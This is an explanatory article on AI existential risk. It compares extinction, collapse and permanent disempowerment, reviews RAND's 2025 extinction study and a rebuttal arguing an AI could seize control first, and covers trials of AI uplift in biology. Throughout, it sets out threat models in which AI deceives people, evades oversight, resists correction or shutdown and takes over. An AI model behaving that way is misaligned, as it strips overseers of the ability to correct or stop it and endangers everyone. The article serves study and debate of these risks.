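# Human extinction and gradual disempowerment as outcomes of advanced AI

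## Extinction, collapse and loss of control: the outcomes compared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the future in two broad ways. A sudden catastrophe might kill most or all people. Or people might live on, perhaps in comfort, while machines take over the running of the economy, culture and the state until nobody can take back control. In the early 1950s, Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the modern argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), named for AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Governments now follow the subject too, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

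Philosophers use *existential catastrophe* for extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents of the concern use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They suggest keeping "existential risk" for extinction, since most of the current debate is about extinction. That would be simpler, but it would exclude by definition a gradual disempowerment that humanity survives, and whether that outcome counts as existential is part of the dispute.

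### Three outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes between extinction, collapse and loss of control. It is a failure-mode analysis, which traces possible routes to failure and the barriers that might stop each one.

Human extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. Nor would it be extinction if everyone became infertile, as long as anyone was still alive. Extinction can happen without collapse or disempowerment happening first. For example, a large enough asteroid could kill everyone even if industry was running normally and people had full control of it until the day it struck.

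Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Survivors might live in scattered farming villages that govern themselves, with no machine directing them, but the knowledge and means of rebuilding would be gone for good. Permanence matters more than how far civilisation falls. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and recovery would not have to restore today's institutions or technologies.

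Under permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. The population could be large, healthy and rich. Parliaments might still meet and people might still vote, but this would not affect anything the AI systems decide.

That last outcome could happen in two ways. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' wishes, and humans might or might not survive. In *gradual disempowerment*, a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated seizure of power.

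### Where "loss of control" fits

Officials mostly write about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or slowly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as worded in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

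Neither definition requires anyone to die. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote that people could lose control permanently without going extinct, and that the resulting futures might range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades outcomes from *deviation* (minor harm) through *bounded* loss of control (great damage that people could still contain) to *strict* loss of control, which is both maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be. A prosperous but powerless humanity fits this scale badly. Its condition would be permanent, so it would not count as bounded, but it might involve too little damage and suffering, by ordinary measures, to count as strict.

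The 2025 edition of the international report drew a more useful distinction between active and passive loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses. In *active* loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The 2026 paper reviews evidence only on power-seeking AI, so its findings are much more relevant to takeover than to slow delegation.

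Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-related disruption broke the food supply. The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses of control have long been possible. An example of a loss of control is therefore weak evidence that a permanent one is coming.

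### Misuse, misalignment and competition

Each of these outcomes could have several causes, and the same safeguard will not work against all of them.

People might misuse AI by giving it a harmful aim. Making AI more obedient offers no protection against this, because the system is already doing what it is told. The relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that nobody can demonstrate uplift without an explicit baseline, and that assistance does not always improve performance.

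AI might also act on goals of its own. *Misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual argument in steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did.
2. Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable system will tend to do both.
3. AI that improves AI could move well past human ability in a short time.
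4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system, it resists.
5. By then it can outplan them.

None of this requires consciousness or hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki are most cautious about the second step. The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking concern *optimal* policies under particular assumptions about the environment and the rewards. A trained system may be far from optimal, and researchers have to test whether it acts on such an incentive.

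Competition is harder to picture because nobody has to intend the result. Developers, companies and states may all value safety and still expect that whoever slows down will lose. In a June 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, compared the process to natural selection. AI systems vary, each generation passes on features to the next, and the most commercially successful variants spread. Competitive pressure would then favour systems that replace human labour over systems that make workers more productive, even if society would prefer the latter. This is an argument by analogy, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that legal liability, coordination between developers and the commercial value of reliable products can all reward caution. They also think competition often causes harm through the other causes, for instance by cutting short the testing that would have caught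 a misaligned system. They treat organisational failure separately, for cases where sensible local decisions add up to a dangerous deployment.

How people sort the causes affects which outcomes they notice. Swoboda and colleagues, who restrict existential risk to extinction, list two pathways. The first is accidents and misuse, and the second is AI with goals that conflict with human interests. They don't list competition as a separate pathway. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, so a reader interested in gradual disempowerment has to look in both categories.

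### What each argument has to show

Showing that AI could kill everyone takes much more than showing that it could do terrible harm. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps in between, and do the same for disempowerment. Their chain of steps to catastrophe can end in extinction, collapse or loss of control. The table shows the chain as it applies to extinction.

| Extinction through catastrophe | Gradual permanent disempowerment |
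| --- | --- |
| A hazard involving AI arises and has serious effects in the world | People transfer consequential authority to AI |
| The harm spreads on a large scale | Meaningful human influence erodes |
| Intervention fails, and the harm becomes a catastrophe for civilisation | Realistic ways of restoring that influence disappear |
| No group of people survives, or the survivors later die out | The loss is permanent, though people live on |

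Each step in an argument for extinction needs its own evidence. Researchers have good reason to believe some of the early steps. Models of interdependent networks, for example, show that failures can cascade from one network to another and that coupled networks can be more fragile than separate ones. But these models don't include people, so they cannot show that a cascade would reach everyone. Human populations are widely dispersed and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, and some could adapt after the institutions around them had failed. An argument for extinction has to explain why these advantages would not be enough for some people to survive. Extinction would also be irreversible, unlike the loss of a government, which survivors can rebuild.

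The disempowerment chain has fewer steps and needs no disaster, but that does not by itself show that it is more likely. The first step is delegation, and people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change their minds. It is harder to show that they would lose that power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so because essential services now run on it and no workable alternative exists. Retained expertise and independent fallback systems would keep the option open. Even without them, an arrangement that is very hard to reverse is still reversible, and a long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible.

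Permanence is the weakest point in both arguments, since no experiment can observe it. The term "meaningful influence" is also vague. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but don't say how to measure it or below what value it counts as lost. They also don't estimate a probability for any outcome or link.

What they do provide is a way of doing the accounting. Let C be a specified AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

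P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that humanity avoids all three outcomes in nine out of ten such catastrophes. The first term is then 1 per cent. If the second term, the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, is 5 per cent, the total is 6 per cent. Someone who considers only catastrophes is in effect assuming that the second term is zero, and so misses most of the total. The second term also remains if humanity gets safely through the *initial phase*, the years in which AI first becomes powerful enough to cause or carry out a global catastrophe.

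Q can also mislead, because it can fall even as the world becomes safer. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent, mostly by preventing the recoverable kind, and the first term falls from 1 to 0.8 per cent. Q then drops from 90 to 80 per cent, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average. Readers therefore learn little about the total risk from a claim that people would probably survive an AI catastrophe, or probably would not, unless it comes with an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

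### The 2023 statement

The best-known public warning about AI, the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, did not distinguish between these outcomes. Its one sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

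The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the 22 words were meant to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks and the remedies (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The Columbia Journalism Review gave the same explanation and added that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like. A text that separated extinction from collapse and disempowerment, or misuse from misalignment, would have reopened those disagreements.

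The organisers did consider disempowerment. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed it with malicious use and misinformation as an *immediate* risk, separate from the possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence. That division leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose their influence. The press release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed AI threatens humanity's future, a belief compatible with extinction, collapse or loss of control. Roose opened his article by calling the danger an "existential threat".

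A signature on the statement is therefore poor evidence of what the signatory expected to happen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed it, and then argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that the conventional picture of one decisive catastrophe overlooks smaller harms that build up over time. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI and an early critic of the statement, said in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that its wording was bound to create alarm and that the people behind it should be more specific about what they feared. The term p(doom), the popular name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is ambiguous in a similar way, because people often give the number without saying which kind of catastrophe they mean.

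## RAND's 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American nonprofit research institution best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The report deals only with extinction. They concluded that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but they could not rule it out.

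### The hypothesis

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) writes that the team started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would have disproved this hypothesis.

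They counted only human extinction, not a global catastrophe or a collapse of society. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. That let them avoid the argument about what goals AI systems will have, and most of their reasoning applies equally to an AI that follows a murderous person's orders. But it also means that their result doesn't give a probability of extinction. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, but doubts that such figures help policymakers and offers none.

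The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it looks, because a merely plausible scenario doesn't refute it. And if three people examine three threats and find no conclusive scenario, there could still be one among the threats they didn't examine. The findings on each threat are therefore more informative than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

### Three threats

The team chose nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the three scenarios simulations, but Vermeer describes something closer to analysis on paper, in which the team worked out what an AI would have to achieve and what obstacles it would face.

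The RAND researchers were most confident about nuclear weapons, finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer thinks that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of them and a nuclear winter followed. This judgement applies only to today's stockpile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast technological progress might bring, also treats a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely with present arsenals, but as much more likely if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude.

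In the report, the team could not determine whether a pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer's Scientific American article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both, the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would still have to reach them.

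The team judged that geoengineering could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, which they said could falsify their hypothesis. But they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

So "very hard" covers three different findings. The team was fairly confident that one scenario would not cause extinction, and left another as an open question. The third threat seems real but may have little to do with AI. In all three cases, the team thought extinction was implausible unless a person or an AI deliberately tried to cause it.

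### Counting the survivors

Vermeer's best-known calculation is short. Suppose a disease killed 99.99 per cent of the people who caught it, and everybody caught it. One person in 10,000 would live. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that leaves more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Each extra nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten:

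| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a large forecasting tournament on existential risk used a similar threshold, counting any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.99994 per cent of humanity to reach that threshold. After the disease, something else would still have to kill more than 99 per cent of the survivors.

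The same paper uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate how likely a pandemic from an engineered pathogen would be to cause human extinction if one happened. The estimate is 0.2 per cent for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, and 3.9 per cent for experts in the field. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20 and concern an event nobody has seen, but both groups thought that the great majority of such pandemics would leave survivors.

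Vermeer's figure is pessimistic in assuming that everyone would be infected, which no known disease has achieved. If just 1 per cent of people escaped infection, 82 million would survive, in addition to those who caught the disease and lived. But the figure is also optimistic, because many of the 820,000 survivors might die before they found each other. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 of them and a town of 10,000 would have one, with no working hospitals and soon no food deliveries. A remote island that the disease never reached would be far better placed, because it would still have a whole community. The total number of survivors is a poor guide to recovery without some idea of where they are and what they have left.

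The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might use several methods at once. Assessing each threat separately can't show how many people would survive a combination, because that depends largely on whether the same people would survive each one. Suppose two disasters would each spare 1 per cent of humanity. If surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, about one person in 10,000 would survive both, or 820,000 people. If the same remote communities survived both, there would be 82 million survivors.

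Surviving the first year would not guarantee long-term survival either. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that a much smaller population would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people were left to rebuild. As a rough illustration, if the survivors and their descendants faced a 1 per cent chance per decade of a disaster that killed them all, the chance of extinction over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. In practice, the risk would be highest in the first few generations and would fall as the population grew and spread out again.

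### What an AI would need

The team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction in any of their scenarios:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the key physical systems behind the threat
3. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough

In Vermeer's account, an AI would need all four conditions to succeed, and might fail even with them. The chance of extinction by these routes therefore can't be higher than the chance of the least likely condition. A reader who gives AI only a 2 per cent chance of ever managing without human maintainers should put the chance of extinction by these routes at 2 per cent or less.

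Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions would probably understate the chance of meeting them all, because the conditions probably aren't independent. An AI able to run its own power stations and factories, for example, would very likely be good at persuasion too. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance, multiplying would give about 6 per cent, but if all four tended to arrive together, the answer would be closer to 50 per cent than to 6. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to, and points out that developers are already working on more autonomous systems and have seen a capacity for scheming and deception in existing ones.

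The third condition looks like the strongest protection for now. Data centres and power grids need many people to run them. The report says that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors. Better robots would weaken this protection, but the study doesn't say when that might happen.

Of these conditions, people worried about misaligned AI are most likely to reject the first, because they expect any killing to be a side effect of some other goal. The condition makes sense in RAND's scenarios, because tracking down the last isolated survivors would take deliberate effort. It makes less sense for an AI that already runs the world and leaves no room for people because it has other uses for the land and energy.

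*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which RAND published that November, draws on the earlier study but defines an existentially threatening AI more loosely. The AI must still have links to physical systems and be able to do without human maintainers, but it doesn't need to have extinction as its objective, only goals "that lead it to threaten human beings on a large scale".

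### Taking control first

In June 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply arguing that RAND had measured the wrong thing. It said that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the other side's ability to resist, that the rest give in. The Observatory argued that an AI could likewise take control with far fewer deaths than it would need to cause extinction directly. Once in control, it could bring about extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

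The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.013 per cent of the country's 9 million people, and the country then surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be roughly a million people, while RAND's 99.99 per cent would be nearly 8.2 billion.

The example can't support a figure that precise. The German army was already inside the Netherlands, and the count leaves out the soldiers who had died in the previous days of fighting. A few months later, the Blitz killed around 43,000 British civilians, about seven times the share of the population killed in the Dutch example, and Britain fought on. In both countries, the ability to keep resisting mattered much more than the number of deaths. This fits the Observatory's general point better than its own arithmetic does.

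The Dutch also expected to live under the occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender, so an AI with that aim would have to conceal it, as RAND's fourth condition requires. Nor could any single commander surrender for the whole world. However, the occupation ended after five years because armies came from outside the country, and no outside army would exist to end a worldwide takeover.

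The two sides are partly answering different questions. RAND (2024), in an assessment of catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security, used "existential risk" to mean human extinction. The Observatory calls loss of control the most important existential threat from AI, whether or not anyone dies later. If the question is whether humanity could permanently lose control, RAND's calculations about survivors don't bear on the answer, because all 8.2 billion people could survive such a loss.

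On extinction, the reply does identify a gap in RAND's argument, but it doesn't fill it. Being scattered and hard to find protects people from an attacker that has to finish before its power supply fails or somebody stops it. An AI that had been in charge for centuries would have no such deadline. It would also not need to hide any more, and it could keep people working as maintainers until it could do without them. But extinction would still require the AI to stay in control and either to want people gone or to be indifferent enough to let them die out. The Observatory says extinction could follow "if desired" but gives no reason to think an AI would want it.

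The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that AI takes lasting control multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies. Someone who put these at 10 per cent and 20 per cent would get 2 per cent overall. The same person could consistently agree with RAND that a direct attempt to kill everyone had only a one in a thousand chance of success, and nearly all of the extinction risk would then come from the route that RAND left out. "Who survives if AI takes power suddenly" covers the chance that everyone dies after AI takes control.

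Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), drawing on experts and the international safety report, lists what AI systems would have to get much better at before they could cause a loss of control: long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list includes two of RAND's four conditions in some form. It omits the objective of extinction and the ability to manage without people, which supports the Observatory's claim that control is a lower bar than extinction. The safety report judged that the systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control.

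RAND has also studied loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) treated such incidents as emergencies in their own right and recommended that developers prepare fast and flexible ways of containing a system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reported on an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was behind the attack. Vermeer's November 2025 paper similarly found the available technical countermeasures unlikely to be reliable, and emphasized prevention.

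These findings make the Observatory's worry more credible, but they don't show that a takeover is likely. The exercise assumed that the AI had already spread through a great many computer systems, and whether it could do so is a large part of the dispute. Vermeer's paper considered only a few extreme measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and excluded more local ones.

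### Threats outside the three

The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It compared RAND's method to looking inside the mind of something vastly smarter than oneself and predicting what it will do.

The extinction team chose threats close to three of the six hazards in RAND's 2024 assessment: nuclear war, climate change and severe pandemics. The other three were AI itself, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Risk managers already know about the threats the team examined, but a list of known threats goes out of date, and AI that speeds up research would make it go out of date faster. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, very rapid progress could produce new destructive technologies and increase the risk of extinction, either because the weapons are more powerful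 or because someone is more likely to use them. As a historical comparison, the paper cites the ten-thousandfold growth in the destructive power of the world's explosives between 1925 and the 1980s. Almost all of that growth came from nuclear weapons, which did not exist in 1925, so even a careful assessment of the explosives of 1925 would have been badly wrong about the next 60 years.

Still, nobody can test the argument that an AI "might invent something", and it could be raised equally against every precaution and every estimate, however good. The Observatory concedes that its own scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove them. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons doesn't carry over to an unknown technology, but part of its reasoning does. Any weapon would have to reach people on remote islands and in polar research stations, and whoever used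 it would have to keep going after the economy had stopped. Anyone who claims that a new weapon would kill everyone has to explain how it would overcome these obstacles.

The Observatory called RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident", which seems a fair criticism of the headline. Studying three known threats, mostly one at a time, can't establish that AI in general would struggle to cause extinction. The Observatory acknowledged that the full report is more careful than the article, and praised RAND's decision to study what AI could do and leave aside what it would want.

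### The argument against a halt

Vermeer then argues that even a possibility of extinction is not reason enough to stop developing AI. Vermeer says that shutting everything down makes sense only for people who don't care much about the benefits, but people care about them a great deal and should not give them up to avoid a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe, even one as bad as extinction. Vermeer would rather reduce the risk of extinction from any cause by cutting nuclear weapons, improving pandemic surveillance and controlling the means of geoengineering. Vermeer also supports AI safety research, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms too.

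Those measures are sensible on almost any view of AI. The case against a halt is weaker and doesn't follow from the study. Someone can value the benefits of AI highly and still want to wait for them. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the team declined to estimate, and on how much a halt would reduce that likelihood, which the team did not study.

The case for a halt depends on how much it would lower the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a halt would delay this by one year, so that 6 million more people would die. If the halt also lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. The lives lost and saved would be equal if the reduction were about 0.07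 percentage points. A reader would have reason to side with Vermeer if they expected a smaller reduction than that, or if they thought the halt would do enough other harm to outweigh the lives saved.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, believes that "human extinction is the default" if governments do not step in to halt AI development. On that view, the benefits of AI hardly matter, because almost nobody would survive to enjoy them.

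A halt might also fail. Axios cites pressure on AI companies from investors and shareholders, and competing models under development in China and elsewhere in the United States. If only the most cautious developers stopped, the risk might barely fall, while the delay would still do some harm. This is a better argument against a partial halt than Vermeer's appeal to the benefits, but it doesn't apply to a halt that everyone observed.

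Other RAND researchers have taken a position close to Vermeer's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put resilience first, so that it can avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops, rather than try to win a race to advanced AI or restrict the pace of progress.

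## AI and engineered pathogens

A RAND team studying extinction risk could not determine whether a pathogen might kill everyone. Most public debate about AI and biology is instead about whether AI makes a deliberate pandemic more likely. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that someone causes such a pandemic multiplied by the chance that it leaves no survivors. AI could raise either probability without raising the other.

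Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a deliberate pandemic over some period is 2 per cent, and that one such pandemic in a thousand would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 50,000. If AI made attacks five times as likely but no deadlier, the chance of extinction would rise to 1 in 10,000. If AI made each attack ten times as likely to kill everyone but attacks no more common, it would rise to 1 in 5,000. Nearly all the experiments so far concern whether AI makes attacks more likely, rather than deadlier.

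### What novices can do with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to one of two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had eight weeks to work through five practical tasks chosen to represent the skills involved in producing a virus. Their only training was in safety and how to use an LLM.

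Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was on a task that 68.8 per cent of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

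Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure AI's effect on completion with any precision, and its result does not prove that AI doesn't help. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Reliably detecting a doubling would have taken about 300 people in each group. The trial did provide fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for novices using the models of mid-2025.

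The difference is much bigger on written and computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using the internet but no AI had already been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three.

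### Why test scores don't carry over

A written test supplies the question, but a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Zhang found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even in written tests the novices missed some of the help available. Hong and colleagues add that the usual tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks but leave out tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that come with practice.

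Practical work also involves a series of steps, and failing at one can undo everything before it. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of getting each of five steps right will complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. Perfect advice on one step raises the overall chance to only 13 per cent. An examiner who tested that step alone would see the score rise from 60 to 100 per cent and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

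Tacit knowledge may explain less of the trial's result than it first appeared to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but novices need more than good advice, and measuring how much better advice helps would take another laboratory trial.

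The trial is therefore already out of date as a guide to current models. Developers had become more cautious while it was being planned and run. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background to obtain such a weapon. In July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Both companies acted as a precaution because they could not satisfy themselves that the models were safe, so their decisions are not evidence that they had measured a large uplift.

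According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had completed an important step in drug development against 14 targets, and said that it had not made these research abilities generally available in its most capable model. The company expects the same abilities to speed up new treatments and, without strong safeguards, to help people do dangerous research.

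Expert forecasts have been more alarming than the laboratory results would suggest. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, reported a study in which leading experts judged that recent AI progress could have made human-caused pandemics five times as likely as a year earlier. This estimate is an informed opinion about a rare event, and it covers all human-caused pandemics, most of which would not come close to causing human extinction.

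### Skill and intent

The main reason to doubt that uplift leads to attacks is that so few capable people have ever tried. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want to cause mass death, and had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make a biological weapon in the 1990s failed.

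This is good evidence that few biologists want to cause a pandemic, but it is less reassuring if many more people gain the ability. Suppose that one person in 10 million would release a pandemic pathogen if they could. The expected number of such people is 0.1 among a million people with the necessary skills, and ten among 100 million. The argument for worrying about novices depends on a large increase in the number of capable people, which would require AI to help novices far more than it did in 2025. It also assumes that people who have never studied biology are about as peaceful as those who have, and nobody knows whether that is true.

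AI could also help people who already have the skills. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology that raised concerns about harmful use. Anthropic blocked them and disclosed the cases in September 2026. The cases don't establish that anyone was developing a weapon, but a trial on undergraduates can't show how much AI would help a scientist who was.

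AI's help to experts may matter more for extinction risk than its help to novices. Bringing novices up to the level of today's specialists would mostly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, but a specialist with AI might do something that no one could do before. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, discusses an experiment published in August 2026 in which AI models designed new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the experiment is far from showing that anyone could design a disease that leaves no survivors. But it weakens the assumption that future threats will resemble known diseases.

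### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Researchers consider it very unlikely that a natural disease could cause human extinction on its own. The 1918 pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous population of the Americas. This is among the worst losses known for any large population, but millions of people survived. Disease is also an uncommon cause of extinction in other species, contributing to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

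People are also widely scattered and can isolate themselves, which RAND's team saw as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Several Pacific island countries kept COVID-19 out for more than a year by closing their borders. Health services can trace cases, isolate the sick and develop vaccines, and even partial success leaves more survivors. These measures don't have to work everywhere, as long as some communities large enough to sustain themselves survive.

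These reasons are weaker against a deliberate attack, because an attacker, unlike a natural disease, might adapt to defeat a quarantine. In a 2017 paper on biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of human extinction primarily from an engineered pathogen extremely low but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30, an estimate that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised as too high. A disagreement this large is hard to resolve because there is no comparable past event to learn from.

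Biologists have also identified possible dangers with no natural precedent. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to one line of research, warning that its product could spread widely and cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale. Records of past epidemics would not reveal a danger that had never existed before, so the warning gives some support to those who won't rule out extinction. It is also an example of scientists noticing a danger early and trying to stop it, since no one had yet completed the work.

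Researchers find extinction by pandemic easiest to take seriously when the pandemic is combined with something else. A severe enough outbreak could interrupt food, water, power and policing, and so kill people it never infected. Gopal and colleagues (2023) considered how pandemics might do this, but their scenarios ended in the collapse of civilisation, not extinction. Communities that grow their own food and have little outside contact would lose least if trade stopped, and would be among the hardest for a disease to reach.

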